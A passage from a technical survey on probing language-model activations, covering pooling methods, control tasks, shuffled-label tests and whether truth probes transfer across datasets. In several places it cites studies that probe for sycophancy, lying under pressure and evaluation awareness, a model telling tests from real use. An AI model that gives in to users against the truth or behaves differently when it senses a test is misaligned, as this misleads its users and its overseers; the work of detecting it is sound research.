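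*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on detection. It selects neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and their effects on the output, without fitting anything to labels. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A single neuron is therefore a reasonable detector when there are no labels, though a probe that can use the whole vector is normally better if labels are available.

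### One attention head at a time

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) probed every attention head of LLaMA-7B separately. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, and paired each question with several true and false answers, for a total of 5,918 pairs. For each pair, they recorded each head's 128 output numbers at the last token. They then fitted one probe per head, 1,024 in all.

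Many heads did no better than chance, but the best one, in layer 14, classified 83.3% of the validation pairs correctly. Picking the best of 1,024 useless heads would add only about 5 points to chance accuracy on a validation set of this size, so luck can't explain the result. Chance accuracy is a little above 50%, because 56% of the answers are false. The random split may also have put near-identical answers to the same question in both the training and validation sets, which would raise the scores.

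A head carries only what it has moved to the token, so these results show where information about truth travels, but little about how much of it the model has. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compares heads with larger components in cases where a model first answers a question correctly, then either keeps or abandons its answer when the user objects. In Gemma 3 4B, probes for whether the model gives in reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3% on the MLP output, while probes on individual heads did well for only a few heads in the middle layers.

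The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the signal as most linearly separable in the attention activations, which the detection accuracies don't support. The evidence for the attention heads is that changing their activations altered the model's behaviour more reliably. The high accuracies also need some caution, because in the paper's example the model that gives in opens with an apology. A probe that reads activations after that point could succeed just by detecting apologies.

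Some heads can also be used to predict a property of a whole text. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) predicted the grades of student essays from single heads and tested each prediction method on essays about a topic absent from its training data. Most heads could distinguish strong essays from weak ones, but for certain combinations of trait and essay topic, heads in layers 1 to 5 and 21 to 25 did worse than those in layers 10 to 16. The best head agreed with human graders more closely than earlier essay-scoring systems did, but Chi and colleagues point out that they chose that head on the test set, so the comparison isn't fair to those systems.

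A probe on a single attention head has few weights, which helps when labels are scarce, but searching for the best head cancels that advantage unless there is a separate validation set. If the goal is only detection, the residual stream or a normalised input is the safer starting point.

### From token scores to a text score

The simplest way to score a text is to read only its last token. Attention can bring in information from every earlier token, so the last token may hold a kind of summary, but only of what the model has moved there. The alternatives combine all the tokens. Suppose a bridge probe scores the seven tokens of "The Golden Gate Bridge is closed." as follows:

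| The | Golden | Gate | Bridge | is | closed | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Averaging these scores gives the same result as averaging the activations and scoring the average, because the probe is linear. With the maximum, the result can depend on whether scoring comes first. A researcher can score each token and take the highest score, as *AxBench* does, or take the maximum of each activation dimension across tokens and score the resulting vector, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) does. That vector may combine values from many tokens and may not resemble any single token's activation.

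An attention probe learns which tokens to weight. It has a query vector $q$, which sets the weights, and a value vector $v$, which does the scoring:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(v \cdot h_t) + b, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}}$$

The weights depend on the activations, so the probe as a whole is no longer linear. If $q \cdot h_t$ is 3 for "Bridge" and 0 for the other six tokens, "Bridge" gets 77% of the weight. The next table gives the sentence's score on its own and in the middle of a 700-token article whose other tokens all score zero.

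| Pooling | Sentence alone | Inside the article |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Highest mean of three neighbouring tokens | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Attention-weighted | 4.7 | 0.17 |

Averaging over all tokens almost completely loses the signal from "Bridge". Attention weighting has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the small weights on the other 699 tokens add up and leave "Bridge" with only 3% of the total. For this reason, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) replaces the weighted average with the highest-scoring token in each of the probe's heads. Another of its designs computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

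### Brief concepts and whole-text properties

Real token scores are noisy, and the noise favours different methods for different properties. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and is independent from token to token. A mention of a bridge raises one token's score by 6, while a genre raises every token's score by 0.1. In a 700-token text, the AUROCs would be:

| Property | Mean | Maximum |
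|---|---|---|
| Bridge: one token raised by 6 | 0.56 | Above 0.99 |
| Genre: every token raised by 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.58 |

The mean suits genre because it combines weak evidence from hundreds of tokens while much of the noise cancels out. The benefit shrinks if tokens in a text share noise, for example from its topic. If the noise had a correlation of 0.01 between tokens, the mean's AUROC for genre would fall from 0.97 to 0.75. More tokens from the same text can't remove shared noise, so a genre probe may gain more from additional training texts than from longer ones.

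The maximum tends to rise with text length, because each extra token is another chance of a high score. In this example, the highest score in a text without a bridge averages 1.4 when the text has seven tokens and 3.1 when it has 700. A threshold that works on sentences could therefore flag many articles without a bridge.

Averaging activations also hides which tokens carried the signal. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a probe recognising French from averaged activations may depend on a neuron for French nouns or one for French verbs. If the probe scores each token before averaging, a researcher can colour the text by score and see which tokens contributed. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for its probes.

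The best method is hard to predict from the name of the property. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* detected environmental, social and governance topics in text. The last token worked best for the environmental task, and the maximum worked best for the other two.

A direction also has to suit the tokens it will score. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fitted its directions only at last tokens, which may explain its poor results for the maximum. Activations at other positions have a different mean and spread, so a direction fitted on all tokens, which the study did not try, might have done better.

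### Do attention probes do better?

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared attention probes with last-token and mean probes on Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, reading three layers in each. Its attention probes can have several heads, each with its own query and values, and a learned preference for earlier or later tokens. All queries start at zero, so at the start of training the probes weight tokens by position alone.

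Mean probes generally beat last-token probes on 11 datasets that included news topics, programming languages and product reviews. An attention probe with eight heads beat the mean probe on most of these datasets, while one with a single head had mixed results. The eight-head probe won on every dataset when both probes used the same optimiser, but not on all of them when the mean probe used an optimiser that suited it better.

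On the text-level datasets from Gurnee and colleagues, the ranking of the simple methods reversed, and the last token did better than the mean. Attention probes had no clear advantage over last-token probes on these datasets. They can imitate a last-token probe by putting all their weight on the final position, but training evidently didn't always reach that solution. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes mostly perform about as well as the better of the two simple methods on a given dataset.

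*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* is more favourable to attention probes. According to EleutherAI, a single-head attention probe did at least as well as every other type on that paper's task, and last-token probes did worse than every method that combines tokens. The two studies used different datasets, optimisers and settings, so their results don't contradict each other. An attention probe is most useful when nobody knows in advance where in a text the evidence will be. If the mean or the last token does just as well on a validation set, the simpler probe is preferable because it is easier to fit and interpret.

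## Is the probe reading the concept or something that accompanies it?

A probe for recipes with an AUROC of 0.98 separates recipes from other texts well, but it may be relying on something other than what makes them recipes. There are several possible explanations, and each needs a different control. The probe may have memorised which words or websites went with the label in its training data. It may respond to numbered steps, which most of the recipes happen to share. Or the model may represent a broader property than the label, such as instructions of any kind, or a narrower one, such as baking.

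### Has the probe memorised its labels?

The control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* measure how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, using the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer. For the control, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "run" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it occurs. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

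| Probe and input | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

On layer 1, the network probe beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones, so its lead on real tags may well come from memorising. Selectivity also complicates the comparison between layers. Layer 1 gives slightly higher accuracy than layer 2, but Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because a word's identity, which is a good clue to its part of speech, is easier to read from layer 1.

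High selectivity makes it unlikely that memorised words explain the score, but the probe could still be relying on surface cues. A probe that labelled every word ending in "-ly" an adverb would do well on real adverbs and badly on random tags, so its selectivity would be high.

Accuracy on random tags also depends on how easily the probe can identify words from the activations, not just on the probe itself. In the table, the same linear probe ranges from 65 to 76%. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its own probing method reached 74% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective method tested, although another of the paper's experiments suggested otherwise.

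Giving each word a random tag doesn't carry over directly to genre, because each text usually occurs only once. The closest equivalent is to give each source a random label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does something similar with positions in a model's reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from one run of the model into another will succeed, which happens more often for early positions than for late ones. In one control, all activations from the same position share a random label, so a probe can predict the label only by identifying the position.

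For the model-written genre chunks, a researcher could assign a random genre to each answer and label all its chunks with that genre. If a probe predicted these labels better than chance on test chunks, it would be relying on features that identify the answer each chunk came from. Keeping all chunks from an answer in either the training set or the test set should bring the probe's accuracy down to chance.

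### What shuffled labels can show

A permutation test shuffles the labels at random across all texts, so that they no longer have any connection with the activations. Bhandari and colleagues did this 1,000 times for each test result and computed

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled AUROC} \ge \text{observed AUROC}\}}{1001}$$

A result counted as significant only if $p$ was at most 0.001, which required that no shuffle of the labels reach the observed AUROC. This rules out luck in a small test set, but the probe could still be relying on a cue that correlates with the real labels, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to the cue as well as to the concept.

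In an extreme example, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, 2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive problems. Accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to 100% at layer 32 of 40, with $p$ below 0.0002 over 5,000 shuffles. But each kind of problem came from a different benchmark, so a probe that identified only the benchmark would make the same predictions.

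Shuffling labels only within groups is more informative. Suppose a collection has 100 texts about software, of which 80 are instructions and 20 are news, and 100 about politics, with the proportions reversed. A researcher shuffles the genre labels among the software texts and separately among the politics texts, then fits a new probe. The shuffled labels still go along with topic exactly as much as before. In a large sample with these proportions, the AUROCs would be:

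| What the activations contain | Real labels | Shuffled across all texts | Shuffled within each topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Topic and genre | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Both probes look excellent when compared with the ordinary shuffle. With the within-topic shuffle, a probe that relies only on topic does no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The chain-of-thought study similarly shuffled labels within each position, and all 50 of its main probes did better with the real labels, by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average in its two models. Position therefore can't explain those scores, but any cue that varies within a position still could.

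### How much effort do the labels take to learn?

Two probes can be equally accurate even if one of them needed far more data to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. Imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits a first block of $t_1$ labels without compression. Both sides train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until label $t_S$. With $K$ classes, the total length is

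$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i\left(y_{t_i+1}, \dots, y_{t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels gives to the correct labels in the next block.

With two classes, a label takes one bit to encode uncompressed, and 0.15 bits if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9. Suppose two probes do no better than guessing until they reach that level, one after 100 of 1,000 labels and the other after 800. The first needs about 237 bits to encode all the labels and the second about 830, even though they end up equally good.

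Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a network that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors, before any context is added, the network was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). The description length was, as expected, longer for the random tags (302,000 bits) than for the real ones (173,000 bits). It was also stable across ten network sizes, while accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of the ten.

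A short description shows that the labels follow some simple pattern in the activations, but the pattern can be a surface cue. If every code sample contains a line starting with "import", a probe can learn the label from a few examples. The description may therefore be shorter for such a cue than for the concept itself.

### Why beating a random model isn't enough

Probes can score well even on a model with random weights. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors, randomised everything above them and still got 95.7% on part-of-speech tagging, against 97.8% for the trained model. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) randomised three recent models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. Its detectors had an average AUC of 0.60 to 0.68 on the randomised models and 0.76 to 0.84 on the trained ones. It attributes the randomised models' scores above the chance level of 0.5 to similarities between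 input embeddings that survive the random layers.

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues infer from a better score on the trained model that their genre probes don't rely on spurious correlations. But training can also help a probe that reads only topic or layout. Suppose that all the code in a collection is about geometry and all the stories are about inventors:

1. In the random model, the vectors for "triangle" and "hypotenuse" are no more alike than those for "triangle" and "soup". The probe has to learn word by word which ones go with code.
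2. Training gives related words similar activations, because similar words tend to follow them. A probe that has seen "triangle" in code samples can then recognise a new sample that mentions only "hypotenuse".
3. Training makes layout easier to read too. To predict that "4." comes after the third item, a model has to keep track of the fact that it is in a numbered list.
4. A probe that detects only geometry, or only lists, therefore scores higher on the trained model than on the random one, just as a genre probe would.

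### Can the words alone do it?

A more direct test for surface cues is to train a classifier on the text alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does this for probes that detect unsafe prompts, fitting the same kind of classifier on the same splits with four inputs: single words, words and word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and the number of characters alone. The word counts use TF-IDF weighting, which gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts. Character sequences did best, so comparing the probes only with the single-word classifier would have made them look better than they should.

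Classifiers that use only word counts often perform nearly as well as probes. In *AxBench*, they averaged 0.914. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), they detected sycophantic responses from Gemma 3 12B with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.97, which was 0.01 to 0.03 below the activation probe. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports 0.90 to 0.98 for detecting toxicity and jailbreaking from words and word pairs alone. In that paper, sentiment was harder to detect from word counts, since phrases such as "not bad" depend on how words combine.

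If a classifier trained on word counts is as accurate as the probe, the dataset can't show whether the probe detects anything more than vocabulary. If the probe is clearly more accurate, it isn't just relying on the words in its training texts. But it could still be detecting the topic instead of the concept, because the language model can connect new words to a familiar topic and a word-count classifier can't.

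Texts with deliberately misleading words make the test harder. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a user's query requires, and included 220 queries whose wording pointed to the wrong answer. The probes were right 79% of the time on the property that each query was meant to disguise. A classifier on word sequences and another on sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate model that summarise a text's meaning) were right about 62% of the time. Outperforming the embeddings is stronger evidence than outperforming word counts, because embeddings also capture similarities between different words.

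### Separating a cue from the label

When a cue and a label always occur together, no later analysis can separate their effects. Sahoo and colleagues tried to do so by predicting the activations from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, then subtracting the prediction. A new probe on what remained was right 33.5% of the time, about chance, and they conclude that format explained the whole separation between the classes. But each class in their data comes from its own benchmark, so subtracting the benchmark's contribution makes the three classes' average activations nearly equal. That would bring a linear probe down to about chance even if the model did represent kinds of reasoning. They acknowledge that this step may remove real signal.

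The remedy is to collect data in which the cue and the label vary independently. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) does this for probes meant to show whether a model distinguishes a test from real use. Studies of these probes usually compare benchmark questions with chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova added casual prompts from an evaluation dataset and had a language model rewrite ordinary user requests as benchmark questions. The table shows how often probes at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B classified each kind of prompt as a test.

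| Prompts | Trained on benchmark questions and chat only | Trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real use, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual training data produced a format detector. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the chat messages. Rewriting the chat messages in an academic tone also made almost no difference.

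The right-hand column is weaker evidence that the second probe detects purpose. All the casual test prompts came from one dataset and all the casual real-use prompts from another, and a language model had rewritten only the real-use prompts in benchmark format. A probe could classify most of these prompts correctly by recognising where each one came from.

### Is the property broader or narrower than its label?

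Even without a misleading cue, a label can fit several properties equally well, and the negative examples decide which of them a probe can learn. Gurnee and colleagues' example of a probe for politicians shows how:

| Text | Is a politician | Is a person | Is political |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Angela Merkel" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "soup" | No | No | No |
| "Lionel Messi" | No | Yes | No |
| "The Democratic Party" | No | No | Yes |

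If the negatives for a "politician" probe are all words such as "soup", then "is a person", "is political" and "is a politician" all fit the labels. Even if 1% of the negatives were people, a probe that only detects people would have an AUROC of 0.995. Adding athletes and musicians to the negatives rules out "is a person", and adding names of parties and parliaments rules out "is political".

Precision and recall can suggest a mismatch between a detector and its label. A detector with high recall and low precision may respond to something broader than the label, and one with high precision and low recall may respond to something narrower. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that responded to every passive verb but also to neighbouring prepositions and some other participles. Another responded to most verbs but not to passive ones.

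These measures can't reveal a property that is missing from the test set. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers when the negatives were random tokens from the papers. But across all the text, titles made up less than half of the tokens that activated it. The rest were section headings, which are so rare among random tokens that they hardly affected the score.

Difference-in-means has the same problem with prompt wording, because its direction contains everything that differs on average between the two sets. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) paired each of six ways of presenting a task as a test with each of six ways of presenting it as real use, giving 36 pairs around identical task text. Directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37.

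The choice of wording could even reverse a conclusion. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and probe score was 0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another. Four models are very few for a correlation, but Noël found both positive and negative correlations in two other model families as well. Averaging over many wordings would help, but using more tasks wouldn't, because the wording stays the same.

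### Predicting activations from several features

An ordinary probe predicts one label from the activations, so it can't show whether that label matters once a related one is taken into account. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction. Their encoding probe predicts the activations from several features at once. For genre, it would be

$$h \approx A\,y_{\text{genre}} + B\,y_{\text{topic}} + C\,y_{\text{layout}} + c$$

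where each $y$ is a list of numbers describing the text, and a linear regression with an L2 penalty finds the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ and the constant $c$. The researcher measures the share of the activations' variance that the prediction misses, removes one feature, refits and measures again. If genre helps only because news texts are usually about politics, removing it makes little difference, since topic already covers that part.

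Shen and colleagues tested the method on BERT and on versions of wav2vec2, a speech model. In the basic speech model, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. Yet removing speaker identity from the encoding probe's inputs hurt its predictions of the activations less than removing speech sounds did. A property can therefore be easy to detect while accounting for little of the activations. In both BERT and the speech models, grammar and word meaning each improved the predictions when the other was already included, and word meaning contributed more.

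The finding about grammar depends on how well the other features capture the words. Shen and colleagues represented each word with a standard 100-number vector, and a linear classifier could predict the part of speech from that vector only 63% of the time. Many words are nearly always the same part of speech, so the vectors evidently leave out some information about the word, and the grammar features may be supplying it.

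Comparisons between features also depend on how many numbers describe each one. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the vectors kept only about 57% of their contribution. Shuffling a feature's values instead of removing the feature gave almost the same results, so the change in the number of inputs doesn't explain them. The method can't account for features that nobody included, and it doesn't show whether the model uses any of the features.

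### A genre probe with topic, length and layout held fixed

The encoding probe can't separate genre from topic if the two always occur together, so the first step is to design texts in which they vary separately. The design below covers five genres: news report, opinion, instructions, narrative and explanation.

1. Write a short fact sheet for each of 100 topics. One might describe a town bridge that closes for repairs in May.
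2. Have a language model write one text per genre from each fact sheet, such as a report on the closure, a column against it, directions for a detour, a story about a ferryman and an explanation of how engineers test cables. The same model writes all five texts for a topic.
3. Make two versions of each text with the same sentences, one as a single paragraph and one as a numbered list. This gives 1,000 texts.
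4. Cut every text to its first 200 tokens, counting the list numbers.
5. Use 60 topics to fit the probes, 10 to choose the layer and 30 for the test, and keep all ten texts on a topic together.

The direction for news is then the average difference between a news report and the other four texts with the same topic $t$ and layout $l$:

$$w_{\text{news}} = \frac{1}{120} \sum_{t,\,l} \left( h_{\text{news},t,l} - \frac{1}{4} \sum_{g \neq \text{news}} h_{g,t,l} \right)$$

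Anything that a topic or layout adds equally to all five genres cancels inside the brackets. The test should also compare only texts with the same topic and layout. With 30 topics and two layouts, there are 60 sets of five texts, and each set gives four pairs of the news report with another text. The share of these 240 pairs in which the news report scores higher is an AUROC that topic and layout can't raise by themselves. A bootstrap should resample whole topics.

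A classifier given only the number of tokens and line breaks should score about 0.5, and so should a probe fitted after shuffling the genre labels within each topic and layout. A classifier given word counts will probably score higher, because words such as "said" and "yesterday" are part of how people write news. Testing the probe on news reports without these words and stories with them would show how much it depends on them.

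Another useful check is to fit a second probe to unbalanced data, in which all the instructions are lists and everything else is in paragraphs, and test it on texts with the layouts reversed. If it ranks instructions written in paragraphs below lists from other genres while the balanced probe doesn't, layout was the easier cue and the balanced data kept the first probe from relying on it.

A drawback of this design is that form is part of what defines a genre. Instructions are often numbered lists, so a probe that ignores numbering loses useful evidence. Code has to be left out, because joining or numbering its lines can break it. The balanced probe therefore tests for something narrower than genre in the usual sense, mainly a text's purpose and the wording that goes with it.

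## Does a probe still work on different text?

Most published probe scores come from a random split of a single dataset. The test texts are new but come from the same source as the training texts, so any cue that runs through the dataset helps the probe on both. A high score therefore predicts performance on more texts collected in the same way, but it is a poor guide to performance on other texts. For example, the detectors of machine-written text still did well on unfamiliar kinds of text, while Devbunova's first probe for test prompts failed once the format changed.

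Testing a probe on a second dataset is the obvious check, but the result can be hard to interpret. Suppose a probe learns to tell right answers from wrong ones on one medical exam, and its AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.60 on another. The second exam may differ in style, the diseases it covers and how its wrong answers were written. It may also be harder, so that even a probe trained on it would do badly.

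### One change at a time

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto tried to separate these changes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a question set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each one once with its correct answer and once with a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair as textbook prose, as a clinical note, in a patient's plain language and in a colloquial register, with instructions to keep wrong answers wrong. This gave 4,000 texts. For example, a formal question about the causes of right-sided heart failure became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in the clinical note and "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" in the colloquial version.

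They asked four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer was medically correct, and fitted logistic regression to the activations at the end of the question. The main probe trained on textbook versions of 400 questions. The tests changed one thing at a time:

- **Register:** the other 100 questions, in all four registers.
- **Specialty:** textbook questions from eight medical specialties, for probes trained on seven others. This used the 351 questions with a specialty label and five random divisions of the specialties.
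- **Dataset:** 500 questions from MedMCQA, which collects Indian medical entrance exams, and 500 from the medical subjects of MMLU, a general benchmark.

| Test texts | Average AUROC | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook register | 0.775 | |
| Patient register | 0.728 | 0.05 |
| Colloquial register | 0.696 | 0.08 |
| Clinical-note register | 0.631 | 0.14 |
| Unfamiliar specialties | 0.753 | 0.03 |
| MMLU-medical | 0.65 | 0.12 |
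| MedMCQA | 0.561 | 0.21 |

The average drop over the three unfamiliar registers is 0.095. It was 0.079 on a smaller set rewritten by Gemini 3 Flash, and removing wrong answers that a judge model considered unfaithful to the original barely changed it. The specialty drop is small on average but depends on the division. For Gemma 3 4B, the change ranged from a loss of 0.09 to a gain of 0.06.

The register results are too favourable because Mishra and colleagues picked the layer with the highest AUROC on the test texts for each model and register. A user with only textbook questions couldn't do this. When the layer is chosen on textbook text alone, the average drop grows from 0.095 to 0.160. The MedMCQA test used layers chosen this way, so the fair comparison is between a drop of 0.16 from changing the register and 0.21 from changing the dataset.

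### What is in the dataset gap?

Mishra and colleagues tested whether question format explains the drop on MedMCQA, whose questions are much shorter than MedQA's. They used Sonnet to expand 100 MedMCQA questions from about 14 words to 58, in the style of MedQA's case descriptions, without changing the answers. In another version, they also used Sonnet to rewrite the answers.

| Version of MedMCQA | Questions | Answers | AUROC |
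|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original | 0.561 |
| Reformatted | Rewritten | Original | 0.559 |
| Fully rewritten | Rewritten | Rewritten | 0.727 |

The second row supports their conclusion that question format isn't the cause. They suspect that the cause is the wrong options, which may be more deceptive in MedMCQA. But the third row suggests that the rewriting is the cause. According to an appendix, Sonnet tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones. A classifier that only counts words had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten MedQA texts and 0.52 on MedMCQA's original answers.

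Mishra and colleagues argue that this cue can't affect their comparisons because the same procedure produced the texts in every condition. The registers and specialties did share a procedure, although the cue may be stronger in some registers than in others, but MedMCQA kept its original answers. When both datasets go through the same rewriter, moving a probe from one to the other lowers its score by only about 0.05, though this is a rough estimate from 100 questions.

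The drop on MMLU-medical may have a similar cause. A probe trained and tested on MedQA's original answers has an AUROC of 0.653, almost the same as the main probe's score on MMLU-medical. So the main probe may have lost only a cue that had inflated its starting score. The score on MedMCQA is about 0.09 lower still, and deceptive wrong options are a plausible reason for that further drop.

A test on 84 medical questions from Reddit, all answered by verified physicians, avoids the length cue. Sonnet extracted a correct claim from each physician's reply and changed a few words to make it wrong, so the two claims were nearly the same length and a word count did about as well as chance (AUROC 0.51). The main probe had an AUROC of 0.695 on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.680 on Llama 3 8B, but only 0.606 and 0.542 on the two smaller Gemma models. At least in the larger models, the probe detects something other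 than length. Some of the wrong claims negated the correct one, which may have helped the probe, because it also tended to reject correct answers that contained "not".

### Is there one direction for truth?

These experiments bear on a dispute about whether models have a single direction for truth. Marks and Tegmark argue that large enough models do, because their probes often worked on statements with a different topic and structure. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed two directions, one that separates true from false statements however they are worded and one that reverses when a statement is negated. *How well do truth probes generalise?* also supports a shared notion of truth. In the middle and late layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, 36% of its probes kept more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the target dataset. But guessing can also pass that 80% threshold. If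 the best probe on a two-way task is right 60% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, which is 83% of the best probe's accuracy.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that an earlier truth probe failed on negated versions of its own training statements. Orgad and colleagues (2025) found that probes transfer between tasks that need similar skills but not between less similar tasks.

Marks and Tegmark suggest a fairly good explanation for the failure on negation, which is that a model may represent how closely two things are associated. Paris is closely associated with France, whether the sentence is "Paris is in France", which is true, or "Paris is not in France", which is false. A probe trained only on sentences without negation can use association instead of truth, and will then rank false negated sentences above true ones.

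In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found this reversal in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 on, but its AUROC on negated ones was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. In the middle layers it worked on both. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more. A test at a single layer could therefore have supported either side of the dispute, depending on the layer. Because of these changes across layers, Poulis and colleagues regard the pair of directions as a stage in the model's processing.

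In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order, negation or translation, and trained new probes on the altered text. A low score therefore means that true and false statements are harder to separate in the activations, whatever direction a probe uses. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC started at 0.96 or more on simple statements and fell as typos, punctuation and word order made the text less predictable to the model. Translation into French or Spanish also lowered AUROC, although the translated text was no less predictable. Negation did not lower it, which confirms that the activations contained the information and the older probes used the wrong direction for it. Some of the fall may be unavoidable, since a typo in a name can make a statement ambiguous.

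A probe can also do poorly on statements harder than those it was trained on. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by two cities. Its AUROC was 0.57 on claims that listed five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82, so their truth could be read along a different direction. The five-city claims are also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

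Results also depend on the prompt. For simple facts, the direction fitted with a preceding question such as "Is the following correct?" was almost at right angles to the one fitted without it. Adding the question also improved transfer in some cases. For example, probes trained on two-step arithmetic did poorly on simple facts without the question but had an average AUROC of 0.96 with it.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that general and specialised truth directions coexist. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the other four but failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two kinds of lying. In one, the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the model was prompted to pretend to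 be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie.

A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them. It could have done so by combining directions specific to different domains, so the result doesn't prove Ying and colleagues' conclusion that a general direction exists and that narrower training fails to find it. For example, suppose truth in factual statements varies along one axis and honesty towards a user along another. A probe with equal weights on both can separate both datasets, even though the two properties have nothing in common inside the model. Showing that the direction is general would require testing the probe on a domain left out of training.

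Their explanation of which probes transfer is more useful. They compare two directions with a version of cosine similarity that takes account of how the test activations vary:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the test activations. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. It accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The formula can't replace a labelled test, because one of the two probes has to be trained on the target dataset.

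Mishra and colleagues believe their results reconcile the two sides by showing that a truth direction is stable within a dataset but fragile between datasets. Their experiment does show that a probe's performance drops a little on a new specialty and more on a new style, especially when the layer is fixed in advance. It doesn't show how much of the drop on a new dataset is due to the dataset itself, since most of it could come from the rewritten answers. All of the texts are also about whether a medical claim is correct, so the experiment can't show whether truth has the same direction in medicine, arithmetic and conversation.

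### Longer texts

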